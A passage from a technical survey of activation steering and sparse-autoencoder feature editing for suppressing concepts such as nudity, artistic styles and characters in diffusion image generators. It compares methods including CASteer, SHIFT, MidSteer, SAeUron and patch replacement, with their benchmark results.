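An activation of $(3, 4)$, whose first coordinate is the concept's component, becomes $(0, 4)$ at strength $\beta = 1$ and $(-3, 4)$ at $\beta = 2$. Strength 1 removes the concept's component but also shortens the activation from 5 to 4, so it has less influence on later layers. Rescaling to the old length gives $(0, 5)$, which enlarges the unrelated component by a quarter. Strength 2 reflects the activation, which preserves its length and the unrelated component but leaves it with as much of the concept's opposite as it had of the concept. The opposite of "nudity" or "Snoopy" can look different in different models.

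The table compares this rule with subtracting a constant $3s$ from every activation. In the last column, a gate skips activations whose dot product with $s$ is negative.

| Activation | Constant $3s$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 2$, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(6, 4)$ | $(3, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(-6, 4)$ | $(-6, 4)$ |
| $(3, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(-3, 4)$ | $(-3, 4)$ |
| $(0, 4)$ | $(-3, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ |
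| $(-1, 4)$ | $(-4, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(1, 4)$ | $(-1, 4)$ |

A constant push is right for only one of the four activations. It removes too little of the concept from the first and disturbs the last two, which didn't contain it. In the last row, the ungated reflection adds the concept to an activation that had none.

### Vectors learned on a frozen model

The early work used h-space, at the U-Net's bottleneck. Asyrp adds a shift $\Delta h$ there. In the formula that *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) gives for it, rewritten in the notation used here, a step is

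$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0(h_t + \Delta h) + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon(h_t)$$

To edit a real photograph, Asyrp first runs the sampler backwards to find the noise that would produce it. It then generates the image again, applying the shift only during an interval when the model determines the high-level content. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports that rescaling the vector gives very similar edits without the asymmetry.

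Hang Li and colleagues showed how to learn a vector for a named concept in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They first generate images from a prompt such as "a female face". They then add noise to these images and ask the frozen model to predict it, using a prompt that leaves out "female". A vector $v$, added in h-space, is the only thing that training can change:

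$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, \text{prompt}, v) \big\rVert^2$$

The vector can lower this error only by supplying what the prompt left out, so it comes to represent "female". The method needs no labels, because the model generates its own training images. But the vector is trained only to add the concept, so subtracting it to suppress the concept is an extrapolation.

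A learned vector can also produce things that prompts can't. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small diffusion models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. With 54 combinations of shape and colour, they could control exactly what each model had seen. They then optimised vectors with the same loss, adding them either to the encoded prompt or in h-space, and used classifiers to count how often the right combination appeared.

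When every combination was equally common in training, ordinary prompts and vectors in prompt space both succeeded more than 90% of the time. Vectors in h-space did worse the more attributes they had to change. The methods separated when the data had gaps:

- Rare concepts: success fell gradually as a concept became rarer, then sharply once it appeared in less than about 1% of the training images. When no training image had a square in front, prompts failed completely, but prompt-space vectors still produced the target more than half the time.
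- Tied concepts: in one dataset, the shape at the back was blue exactly when it was a circle. Prompts could not separate the two attributes, while vectors did so with moderate success.
- Missing captions: when the training captions named fewer than two of the four attributes, average success fell below 30% even with steering.

A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't draw something. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also corrected a few failures in Stable Diffusion, for example by making a person walk left instead of right. But someone must first collect images of the target, which is difficult for the rare concepts where a vector would help most.

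### CASteer: removing the concept patch by patch

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers and needs no training. It computes a vector for each layer by averaging the difference in outputs between paired prompts over all image patches, using 50 pairs for an object or character and 210 for an abstract concept such as nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it computes a separate vector for every denoising step.

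Generation then applies the proportional rule above to each patch separately, with $\beta = 2$. In a picture of Snoopy, the dot product is high on the patches that show the dog and low elsewhere, so the rule acts as a rough mask around the dog. An optional step, which the paper calls clipping, sets negative dot products to zero.

The proportional rule turned out to be essential. With a constant push of strength 2, Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 78.5 to 72.7, compared with 48.5 under the gated proportional rule. A constant push against nudity also raised FID on ordinary captions from 14 to 55, while the proportional rule left it at 13. (These object scores appear to use a version of the CLIP score that multiplies the similarity by 250, so they run higher than the scores near 31 quoted for captions.)

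When used to suppress nudity, the gated version cut the number of exposed body parts detected in images generated with I2P prompts from 646 to 7. It was much less effective against all seven I2P categories together, reducing the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 25.6% when it used the average of their vectors. When it suppressed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's recognition of that style fell from 95% to 25% of images, and recognition of four other artists fell from 95% to 86%.

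The next table compares CASteer with three training-based methods for removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures how much the images differ from the unmodified model's.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP | Mickey, CLIP | Mickey, FID | Dog, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 78.5 | 74.7 | (is the reference) | (is the reference) |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 9.0 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 10.1 |
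| Receler | 45.7 | 55.6 | 143.5 | 68.9 |
| CASteer, gated | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 31.8 |

DoCo removes Snoopy almost as well as CASteer and changes the other characters far less. CASteer does better when a prompt describes the character without naming it. When Mickey was the target, SPM and DoCo both still produced images of him for prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". In 185 comparisons on such prompts, people judged that CASteer's image showed less of Mickey 156 times and SPM's did 4 times, with 25 ties. EMMA found a similar weakness in methods that change the weights, and CASteer's results suggest that acting on activations can help.

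For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues computed the vectors on SDXL-Turbo, a version distilled to work in one step, and reused them at every step of the full model. Preparation with fifty pairs took about seven minutes on an older graphics card. Without the gate, the rule is a plain matrix multiplication, so a developer can fold it into the layer's last weight matrix. The method then changes the model's weights and adds no time to generation.

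### SHIFT: the same idea in a diffusion transformer

FLUX.1 uses MMDiT's joint attention instead of cross-attention. In its first 19 blocks, text and image have separate streams of activations, and each block adds an update to both. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream after each of these blocks.

They argue that steering only the block's update would be incomplete. Suppose the text stream is a single number that enters a block at 2 for a neutral prompt and 3 for a prompt with the concept, and the block adds 1 and 1.5 respectively. The concept prompt leaves the block at $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$. Correcting only the neutral prompt's update gives $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$, while correcting the state after the block gives 4.5.

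This argument is exact for only one block at a time. When every block is steered, the stream is already shifted when it enters each later block, so the full correction would overshoot. The experimental evidence is stronger. Without the prompt gate described below, steering attention outputs left 122 nudity detections with an FID of 33.9, while steering after the blocks left 112 with an FID of 32.1.

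SHIFT keeps a separate unit vector for each text position, averaged over 20 prompt pairs for an object and 135 for nudity. It computes them only at the first denoising step. The strength of the push is

$$\alpha = \gamma \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot c$$

where $\gamma$ is a base strength. The factor $c$ is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, limited to between 0 and 0.15. A small linear classifier reads the text activations at each block and estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present. The middle factor, which SHIFT caps at 20, is therefore the odds of the concept, the same weight that Dynamic Negative Guidance uses.

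With $\gamma = 225$ and $p = 0.5$, a prompt with similarity 0.10 gets a push of 22.5, and one with similarity 0.40 gets 33.75, the maximum for that $p$. A prompt with negative similarity gets no push. SHIFT also shifts the single vector that summarises the whole prompt, but shifting that vector alone barely affected Snoopy.

After each push, SHIFT rescales the activation to its old length. This prevents a strong push from inflating the activation, but it also shrinks content unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept lies along the first axis. Subtracting $(9, 0)$ from $(3, 4)$ gives $(-6, 4)$, and rescaling to length 5 gives about $(-4.2, 2.8)$, so the unrelated second component shrinks by about 30%.

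The table shows each method's nudity detections on I2P and FID on ordinary captions. The SHIFT figures for FLUX.1 [dev] use vectors computed on FLUX.1 [schnell], its distilled four-step version. CASteer's FID uses 30,000 captions and SHIFT's uses 5,000.

| Method | Generator | Detections, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | SD 1.4 | 646 → 7 | 14.04 → 13.02 |
| CASteer | SDXL | 282 → 26 | 13.29 → 13.37 |
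| CASteer | SANA | 91 → 2 | 22.65 → 23.51 |
| SHIFT | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 612 → 105 | 31.63 → 31.91 |
| SHIFT | FLUX.1 [dev] | 605 → 156 | 35.83 → 35.00 |
| SHIFT | SD 3.5 | 267 → 29 | 28.29 → 27.60 |

CASteer works on SANA because SANA is a transformer that still has cross-attention. Suppression is weakest on the two FLUX models. Most of the 105 remaining detections on FLUX [schnell] are bellies, armpits, feet and buttocks. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 190 to 22, but the male count rose from 10 to 12.

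Konovalova and colleagues also compared SHIFT with methods that change the weights. The best of these left 342 detections on [schnell], but only 173 on [dev], close to SHIFT's 156. They warn that several of the other methods came from older models and had no recommended settings for FLUX, so the results may understate those methods' performance.

SHIFT handles broad unsafe content better than CASteer did, though on a different model. With a separate vector and prompt gate for each of the seven I2P categories, it cut the share of inappropriate images on [schnell] from 40.6% to 14.0%. It also suppresses some concepts that the prompt describes indirectly. For "Charlie Brown's dog", the image's similarity to Snoopy fell from 24.6 to 17.0, compared with 28.0 to 14.4 when the prompt used the name.

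[schnell] generates an image in four steps. Steering only the first two removed Snoopy as effectively as steering all four, while steering only the last two did almost nothing. Steering the first seven or so blocks also had far more effect than steering the last seven, although steering all of them worked best.

### Replacing one concept with another

*CASteer* and *SHIFT* show, mainly with sample pictures, that their vectors can also add or replace concepts, such as adding a smile or turning a woman into a man. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) measures replacement and derives a formula for it.

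A simple way to replace a horse with a motorcycle is to reflect activations along the line between the two concepts. Suppose horses lie along $(1, 0)$ and motorcycles along $(0, 1)$. The reflection swaps the two coordinates, so a horse at $(3, 0)$ becomes a motorcycle at $(0, 3)$. It also turns a motorcycle at $(0, 4)$ into a horse at $(4, 0)$, which is unwanted when the goal is only to replace horses.

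MidSteer moves activations in one direction only. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the covariances of the activations with the labels "horse" and "motorcycle", $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all activations. For one pair of concepts, the paper's matrix formula reduces to

$$h' = h + m\,(u_2 - u_1), \qquad m = \frac{u_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{u_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u_1}$$

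The number $m$ estimates how much "horse" the activation contains, and the formula replaces that amount with "motorcycle". The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. In the example, with $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma$ the identity matrix, $(3, 0)$ still becomes $(0, 3)$, but $(0, 4)$ has $m = 0$ and doesn't change.

The paper proves that MidSteer's edit changes the activations least on average, in squared distance, among all affine edits that give the source label the covariance that the target label had before. An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Setting $u_2 = 0$ turns the formula into erasure. If the activations also have zero mean and the identity as their covariance matrix, the formula becomes the ordinary rule at $\beta = 1$.

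The proof covers only linear information at one layer. A later layer could still recover the concept nonlinearly, and the theorem doesn't measure changes in the image. It also places no condition on images that already contain the target. These stay intact only if $m$ is near zero for them, which depends on how separate the two concepts are in the activations.

On SDXL, horses and motorcycles were separate enough. The table gives CLIP scores for similarity to each concept, and FID measures the change from the unsteered images.

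| Method | Horse prompt: horse / motorcycle | Motorcycle prompt: horse / motorcycle | Motorcycle prompt, FID | Cow prompt, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.0 / 49.1 | 51.8 / 70.7 | (is the reference) | (is the reference) |
| CASteer, $\beta = 2$ | 52.1 / 69.5 | 68.3 / 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 / 68.7 | 51.9 / 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

MidSteer and the plain reflection, CASteer without its gate, both turn horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer leaves motorcycles unchanged. In the two-number example, the gate would also have left the motorcycle unchanged, because the motorcycle's dot product with the horse-minus-motorcycle direction is negative. MidSteer's only clear practical advantage over a gated reflection is therefore that a developer can fold it into the weights. It also takes more preparation, using 50,000 samples to estimate $\Sigma$.

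The results for replacing violence with peace are less clear. At strength 5, MidSteer cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, and the plain reflection cut it to 20.8. In the paper's table, the reflection has a higher peace score than MidSteer (96.5 versus 94.0), although the text says MidSteer's is the highest. MidSteer also had the highest FID of all, at 134.6. The normal strength in the theory is 1, so a strength of 5 goes well beyond the edit described in the theorem.

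### A trained control for style

For an illustrator, the useful question is whether turning up the strength gives steadily more of the concept. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained a control for this. A small network turns the prompt into a code $v$ of 16 numbers, and further small layers turn the code into a scale $g(v)$ and a shift $b(v)$ for the U-Net's normalised activations $\tilde h$. The change to each activation is

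$$\Delta h = s\, f(t)\,\big(g(v) \odot \tilde h + b(v)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and $s$ is the strength that the user sets. At $s = 0$ the output is exactly the original model's. The schedule $f(t)$ is low in the early steps and rises later, so that the style changes while the layout mostly stays.

Training took about 20 minutes on roughly 250 images per style, and the trained parts are 0.1% of the U-Net's size. In all four styles tested, raising $s$ always increased similarity to the style and reduced similarity to the original image.

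Wu and Summa compared this with LoRA, a common way of adding a small trained correction to a model's weights. The table gives results for Art Nouveau when the two methods' outputs are about equally similar to the original image.

| Similarity to original: steering / LoRA | Gain in style: steering / LoRA |
|---|---|
| 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 / 0.0094 |
| 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 / 0.0170 |
| 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 / 0.0249 |

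The last comparison gives steering a slight advantage, because the steered images had moved further from the originals. At still higher strengths, LoRA's gain in style began to fall. All these measures come from CLIP, which captures brushwork poorly, and the study had no human raters. Wu and Summa did not test suppression, so a smooth increase in style is no evidence that a negative $s$ would remove a style.

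### Signs of a bad vector or strength

Steering can change unrelated images even when their CLIP scores barely move. When SHIFT removed Snoopy from FLUX.1 [schnell], the score for pictures of legislators fell from 21.9 to 21.3, but their FID from the unsteered images was 57. The pictures still showed legislators, but noticeably different ones. Suppressing all seven unsafe categories on FLUX.1 [dev] lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 30.9 to 28.6, a large drop for this measure.

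Small objects are particularly difficult to remove. Konovalova and colleagues tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles, and two people checked the images without knowing which ones were steered. At the highest strength, the target was still present in 49% of images, down from 85%. The area outside the target also changed more as strength increased, with its LPIPS (a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical images) rising from 0.27 at the lowest strength to 0.54 at the highest.

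A second problem is that several concepts may share nearly the same direction. In SHIFT, the vectors for unsafe categories had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.96 with one another, so an operator would find it hard to suppress sexual content while allowing violence. Adding such similar vectors together also produces a much stronger push than adding unrelated ones. Six unit vectors with an average similarity of 0.89 add up to a length of 5.7, compared with 2.4 if they were at right angles. Part of the similarity may come from the prompt pairs, because every category used the same 135 base prompts with a different ending. Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for more separate directions.

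A fixed strength rarely suits every prompt. At a base strength of 225, SHIFT's median push ranged from 0.69 to 10.90 across categories of I2P prompts and was about 28 on Snoopy prompts. Without the upper limit on $c$, the push on prompts closely related to nudity was so strong that it could remove the person from the picture along with the nudity.

Stronger steering can even bring the concept back. Without its gate, CASteer suppressed nudity less well on SANA at $\beta = 3$ and above, and on SDXL at $\beta = 4$ and above. The proportional rule may explain this, because at $\beta = 4$ it turns an activation of $(-1, 4)$ into $(3, 4)$.

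## Steering single features found by sparse autoencoders

A steering vector captures everything that differs between two sets of prompts, which may be partly why SHIFT's vectors for different unsafe categories were nearly parallel. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find more specific directions. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from a large collection of activations, and represents each activation using only a few of them. If one feature responds to horses and little else, an operator can try to suppress horses by changing only that feature.

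### How an SAE splits an activation

A Top-K SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder computes a value for every feature from an activation $x$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. An extra loss term revives features that have stopped activating.

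In a made-up example with $b = 0$ and $K = 1$, three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder uses the same directions, the activation $(3, 4)$ gives the values 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. With more features than dimensions, the SAE can describe this activation using one feature instead of two.

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each activation had 1,280 numbers, and the SAE represented it with 32 of 20,480 features. The chosen cross-attention block produces 256 activations per denoising step, one for each patch of a 16 by 16 grid. The SAE for objects took 28 hours to train on one graphics card and left 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The SAE for styles took 59 hours and left 20% unexplained.

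### Matching a feature to a concept and changing it

Training without labels doesn't reveal what a feature stands for. Cywiński and Deja find the features for a concept $c$ by comparing activations from prompts with and without it. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the average value of feature $i$ with the concept and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ the average without it, both at the same denoising step. The score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

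Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. A feature that accounts for 2% of the activity in images with flowers and 0.1% in other images scores 0.019. The method selects only the highest-scoring features, on average 1.9 per object and one per style.

During generation, the SAE encodes the activation at every patch. If a selected feature's value $z_i$ is above its average over all the validation prompts, the method replaces it with

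$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,z_i$$

where the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative. The decoder turns the edited features back into an activation, the method adds back the part of the original that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, and the result goes on to the next block.

In the example above, suppose the third feature stands for horses and $\mu_i(c) = 0.5$. At $\gamma = -1$, its value changes from 5 to $-2.5$ and the activation becomes $(-1.5, -2)$. At $\gamma = -30$, the activation becomes $(-45, -60)$, which is 15 times as long as the original. The formula multiplies by $\mu_i(c)$, so the same $\gamma$ has a stronger effect on a feature with a high average, although Cywiński and Deja describe $\mu_i(c)$ as normalising the multiplier.

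On UnlearnCanvas, a multiplier of $\gamma = -1$ was enough for every style. Unlearning accuracy was 96.8%, and the model still drew more than 98% of the other styles and of the objects correctly. Objects were harder to unlearn, with an accuracy of 84.2%. The model then drew only 76.8% of the styles correctly, and the best multiplier ranged from $-1$ for flames to $-30$ for cats. Steering added about 10% to the generation time.

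Features can also strengthen a concept. Cywiński and Deja added positive multiples of a style's feature directions to the activations with an empty prompt and obtained images in that style. They showed this only with sample pictures.

### What the later designs change

The main design choices are where to attach the SAE and how to tie a feature to a concept. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applies an SAE to the encoded prompt before it reaches the denoising network. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEmnesia* that this can leave a model open to adversarial prompts that exploit representations deeper in the network. They attach their SAE to the same cross-attention block as SAeUron but add labels to the training.

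An SAE trained without labels may spread one concept over several features. SAEmnesia takes a trained SAE, assigns each concept its highest-scoring feature and continues training. Whenever a concept is present, it adds the loss $-\log \text{sigmoid}(v_i)$, which falls as $v_i$, the assigned feature's value before TopK, rises. Another term penalizes correlation between object features and style features.

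For flowers, the top score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. An operator now tries only seven multipliers per concept, instead of 210 combinations of multiplier and number of features. Unlearning accuracy for objects reached 94.7%, compared with 87.2% in the team's rerun of SAeUron. Removing many objects still makes the model lose other concepts. After nine removals, accuracy was 92.4%, but the model retained only 60.9% of everything else. The training also does nothing to separate similar objects, such as cats and dogs.

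In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) align SAE features with named concepts at the U-Net bottleneck of models that generate faces, dogs or churches. Their SAE uses a penalty instead of a TopK step to keep most features near zero. After training it, they fit a linear map from the features to a change in the activation, using CLIP to check whether the change produces, for example, a smile. The features with the largest weights in that map then represent the concept. The edit direction is therefore trained for a visible effect, whereas SAeUron uses a direction that the SAE learned only for reconstruction.

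He and colleagues use these edits to test what the features mean, not to suppress concepts. They divide the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, editing one feature gave a ratio of 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best existing editor and 3.2 for Asyrp. The test used only 32 images per attribute, and results varied widely between images. As the edit grew stronger, the ratio stayed nearly constant with one feature but fell with several. Even with one feature, unwanted changes grew along with the smile.

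Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, published in October 2026, use one dictionary for four attention blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. Small adapters adjust for differences between blocks, and learned offsets adjust for the step. One SAE with 28.1 million parameters replaces four with a total of 104.9 million. For each block, the method selects the ten highest-scoring features and subtracts their directions $d_j$ from the block's output $h$:

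$$h' = h - \lambda\,\sigma \sum_j g_j\,w_j\,z_j\,d_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical scale of the block's activations, $w_j$ is a timing weight that averages 1, and $g_j$ falls from 1 for the top feature to 0.1 for the tenth. At $\lambda = 10$ and $w_j = 1$, the top feature's contribution changes from $z_j$ to $-9z_j$, and the tenth's becomes zero. A cap limits the average relative change at each step to 0.2. The SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, but the method keeps that part intact because it subtracts from the original activation.

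On 142 I2P prompts, SharedSAE cut the number of images with detected nudity from 59 to 1, and the remaining detection was a foot. The best earlier method in the comparison left 16, but that figure came from another team's paper. Styles were much harder to remove, and even steering 50 features per block only weakened styles such as cyberpunk and Van Gogh. Some features also cover more than one concept. One responds to the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it for one animal can affect the others. After the method removed a green truck, green appeared in the background where the truck had been.

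### A transcoder that replaces a layer

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]. It uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. The method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that passes the encoded prompt to the denoising network and a second small network that handles a summary of the prompt. This permanently changes the model, so it is concept erasure rather than steering.

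To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the 32 features that are active for each word of the concept's name and changes their directions so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt. Suppose a concept feature has the value 4, and its counterpart for the empty prompt has the value 2 and direction $e$. BLOCK changes the concept feature's direction to $0.5e$, so it now contributes $4 \times 0.5e = 2e$, the same as its counterpart. The two match exactly only when the concept feature has the value recorded beforehand, and the change also affects any other word that activates the same feature.

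On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK's unlearning accuracy for objects was 68.0%, compared with 64.5% for a version of SAeUron adapted to that model and 84.5% for UCE, an older weight-editing method. BLOCK retained other objects best, at 93.0%, compared with 90.1% for SAeUron and 82.2% for UCE.

BLOCK scored 88.6% for styles on FLUX, but this is less impressive than it looks because the judging model recognised the intended style in only 31.8% of the untouched model's images. The untouched model would therefore score about 68%, roughly the same as UCE's 67.4%. For nudity on FLUX.1 [dev], BLOCK cut detections from 605 to 153, almost the same as SHIFT's 156. Preparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 took about 100 minutes, after which removing each concept took less than a second. Generation took an extra 0.6 seconds per image.

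### Good detection, damaged images

In *Look But Don't Touch*, published in June 2026, Cassano and colleagues tested whether a feature that detects a concept also controls it well. Good evidence shows that features can detect objects. Heatmaps of the selected features follow the object across styles and become sharper as the image forms. SAeUron told objects apart with high accuracy at most denoising steps, using only about two features per object. Facial attributes are harder to detect with a single feature. In CASL, one feature separated smiling faces from others 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while 16 features reached 99%.

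The team tested control by steering with four SAEs. SAeUron and SAEmnesia scale features as described above. G-SAE, which the team adapted from language models, also trains with labels. Surkov and colleagues trained the fourth SAE on SDXL Turbo. With G-SAE and this fourth SAE, the team subtracted a fixed amount of the concept's direction at every patch where the feature detected the concept.

They then compared activations with and without steering. Unsteered activations had lengths of around 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000. The table's middle columns show the percentage of individual values and of activation lengths that fell outside the unsteered distributions at each method's median multiplier. The last column gives the artifact rate, as judged by a vision-language model. For unsteered images, the rate was 2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% on SDXL Turbo.

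| SAE | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 |

The typical damage was a grey or white blob, a faint silhouette or a nearly blank picture. Weaker multipliers avoided this in the sample images of horses, but left the horses partly visible. One likely cause of the damage is that a feature is normally either absent or positive during SAE training. A large negative value produces a combination that did not occur in training for either the SAE or the diffusion model.

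The table only partly supports this explanation. The SAE with the most out-of-range values has the highest artifact rate, and G-SAE, which has the fewest, has the lowest. But almost all of G-SAE's activations have abnormal lengths, so activation length alone is a poor predictor of damage.

The damage was even more common for nudity. Steering one feature with SAEmnesia reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 743 to 47, but 98% of the steered images had artifacts. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.0 to 14.7, so it did not reveal the damage.

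### Replacing patches instead of scaling features

The team's alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the SAE only as a detector. At each step, it marks every patch where a feature for the concept is above its average value. It then replaces the activation at each marked patch with one copied from a randomly chosen unmarked patch in the same image. The network therefore receives only activations that it produced itself at that step, and there is no multiplier to tune.

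The next table gives percentages for steering, then for replacement. The last two columns show how often a classifier still recognised other objects and styles.

| SAE | Artifact rate | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 → 16.3 | 87.2 → 85.4 | 85.6 → 81.1 | 74.1 → 86.6 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 → 15.5 | 94.7 → 91.4 | 91.4 → 91.9 | 88.5 → 98.0 |
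| G-SAE | 43.1 → 22.5 | 78.1 → 94.0 | 96.1 → 96.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0 → 8.0 | 13.9 → 14.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 | not tested |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement lowers unlearning accuracy by a few points but damages far fewer images and preserves styles better. The benefit varies by object. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object.

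People saw an even larger improvement than the automatic judge did. In the human study of 150 images, they found artifacts in 10.0% of the images made with replacement, compared with 90.7% of SAEmnesia's. In a second study, 26 people compared the two methods on 47 pairs of images. Of 1,183 judgments, 885 favoured replacement, 42 favoured SAEmnesia and the rest were ties. In 231 of the ties, nearly a fifth of all judgments, the person rated both images bad.

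The result on SDXL Turbo is much weaker than its low artifact rate suggests. The classifier recognised about 86% of the other objects, so it misses roughly 14% of objects that nobody tried to remove. An unlearning accuracy of 14% is therefore what an untouched model would be expected to score. Steering apparently damaged 61% of the images without removing the objects, while replacement mostly left the objects in place and added few artifacts. The team's combined score, which averages accuracy, retention and freedom from artifacts, still rose from 46.2% to 64.2%.

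Information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches, so the team also tested padding, which extends the marked area by one or two patches in each direction. Each cell below gives the unlearning accuracy, how well other objects were kept, and how well styles were kept.

| Padding | SAeUron | SAEmnesia | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1 / 95.6 / 98.0 | 77.8 / 95.7 / 99.3 | 93.3 / 95.4 / 97.0 |
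| 1 | 85.4 / 81.1 / 86.6 | 91.4 / 91.9 / 98.0 | 94.0 / 96.1 / 95.9 |
| 2 | 88.8 / 84.6 / 84.0 | 93.9 / 85.2 / 96.0 | 91.7 / 84.6 / 97.0 |

Without padding, SAeUron's features leave half of the target objects recognisable. One patch of padding fixes most of this and is the team's default. A second patch helps SAeUron slightly but makes SAEmnesia and G-SAE lose more of the other objects. G-SAE hardly needs padding, perhaps because its features already cover the whole object.

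Copying from a random patch also worked better than copying from the nearest unmarked one. In one comparison, using the nearest patch lowered unlearning accuracy from 77.8% to 59.5%, probably because patches close to the object still contain some information about it.

For SAEmnesia with one feature, replacement lowered nudity detections from 47 to 27 and the artifact rate from 98% to 39.7%. With two features, it lowered detections from 9 to 7. For SAeUron, it raised them from 18 to 21.

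Replacement can only remove concepts, because patches copied from elsewhere in the image can't add a concept the image lacks. It also works poorly for styles, because there may be no clean patch to copy, in which case the method falls back on random noise. Cassano and colleagues tested it only on objects and nudity.

### Whether features can still serve as controls

Cassano and colleagues conclude that features with a clear meaning don't necessarily make good controls. Their results support this for strong negative scaling on the models they tested, but don't rule out gentler ways of using features. The multipliers in the original methods were chosen mainly for unlearning and retention, without a penalty for artifacts. The study reports no artifact rates for setting a feature to zero or for rescaling the edited activation to its original length, as SHIFT does. It also didn't test dense steering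 vectors, so it can't show whether SAE features damage images more than such vectors do.

CASL suggests that a feature can be useful for steering if training links it to a visible effect. But its edits are mostly moderate changes to faces, such as adding a smile or a beard, and these are easier to make than removing an object that the prompt asks for.

SharedSAE's cap on each change might prevent the extreme activations that Cassano and colleagues found, but Lei and Yao don't report how far the steered activations moved from their normal range. They give no FID, CLIP score or artifact rate for the steered images. Their only evidence on image quality is sample pictures, in which the full method replaces a horse more cleanly than a version without the timing adjustment. NudeNet would count a blank image as safe, so the drop from 59 detections to 1 doesn't show that the remaining pictures are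 usable.

Kumar and colleagues measure image quality by FID, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 BLOCK scores better (51.9) than the two weight-editing methods they compare it with (54.7 and 62.3). However, they leave out images generated from prompts for the removed concept, where Cassano and colleagues found the damage.

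## Restricting the change to the right region, step and prompt

Patch replacement preserves most of the picture because it changes only the patches where a feature detects the concept. Interventions like this can be restricted in three ways, each of which protects something different.

- Region: change only the part of the image that shows the concept. This protects the background and anyone else in the picture.
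- Step: act during only some of the denoising steps. This protects what the other steps settle, such as the layout or the fine texture.
- Prompt: act only when the prompt or the forming image points to the concept. This protects pictures that would never have contained it.

A method can restrict only one of the region, step and prompt. Negative guidance limited to the first ten steps, for example, still changes the whole picture for every prompt.

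### SafeCtrl: find the region, then change it

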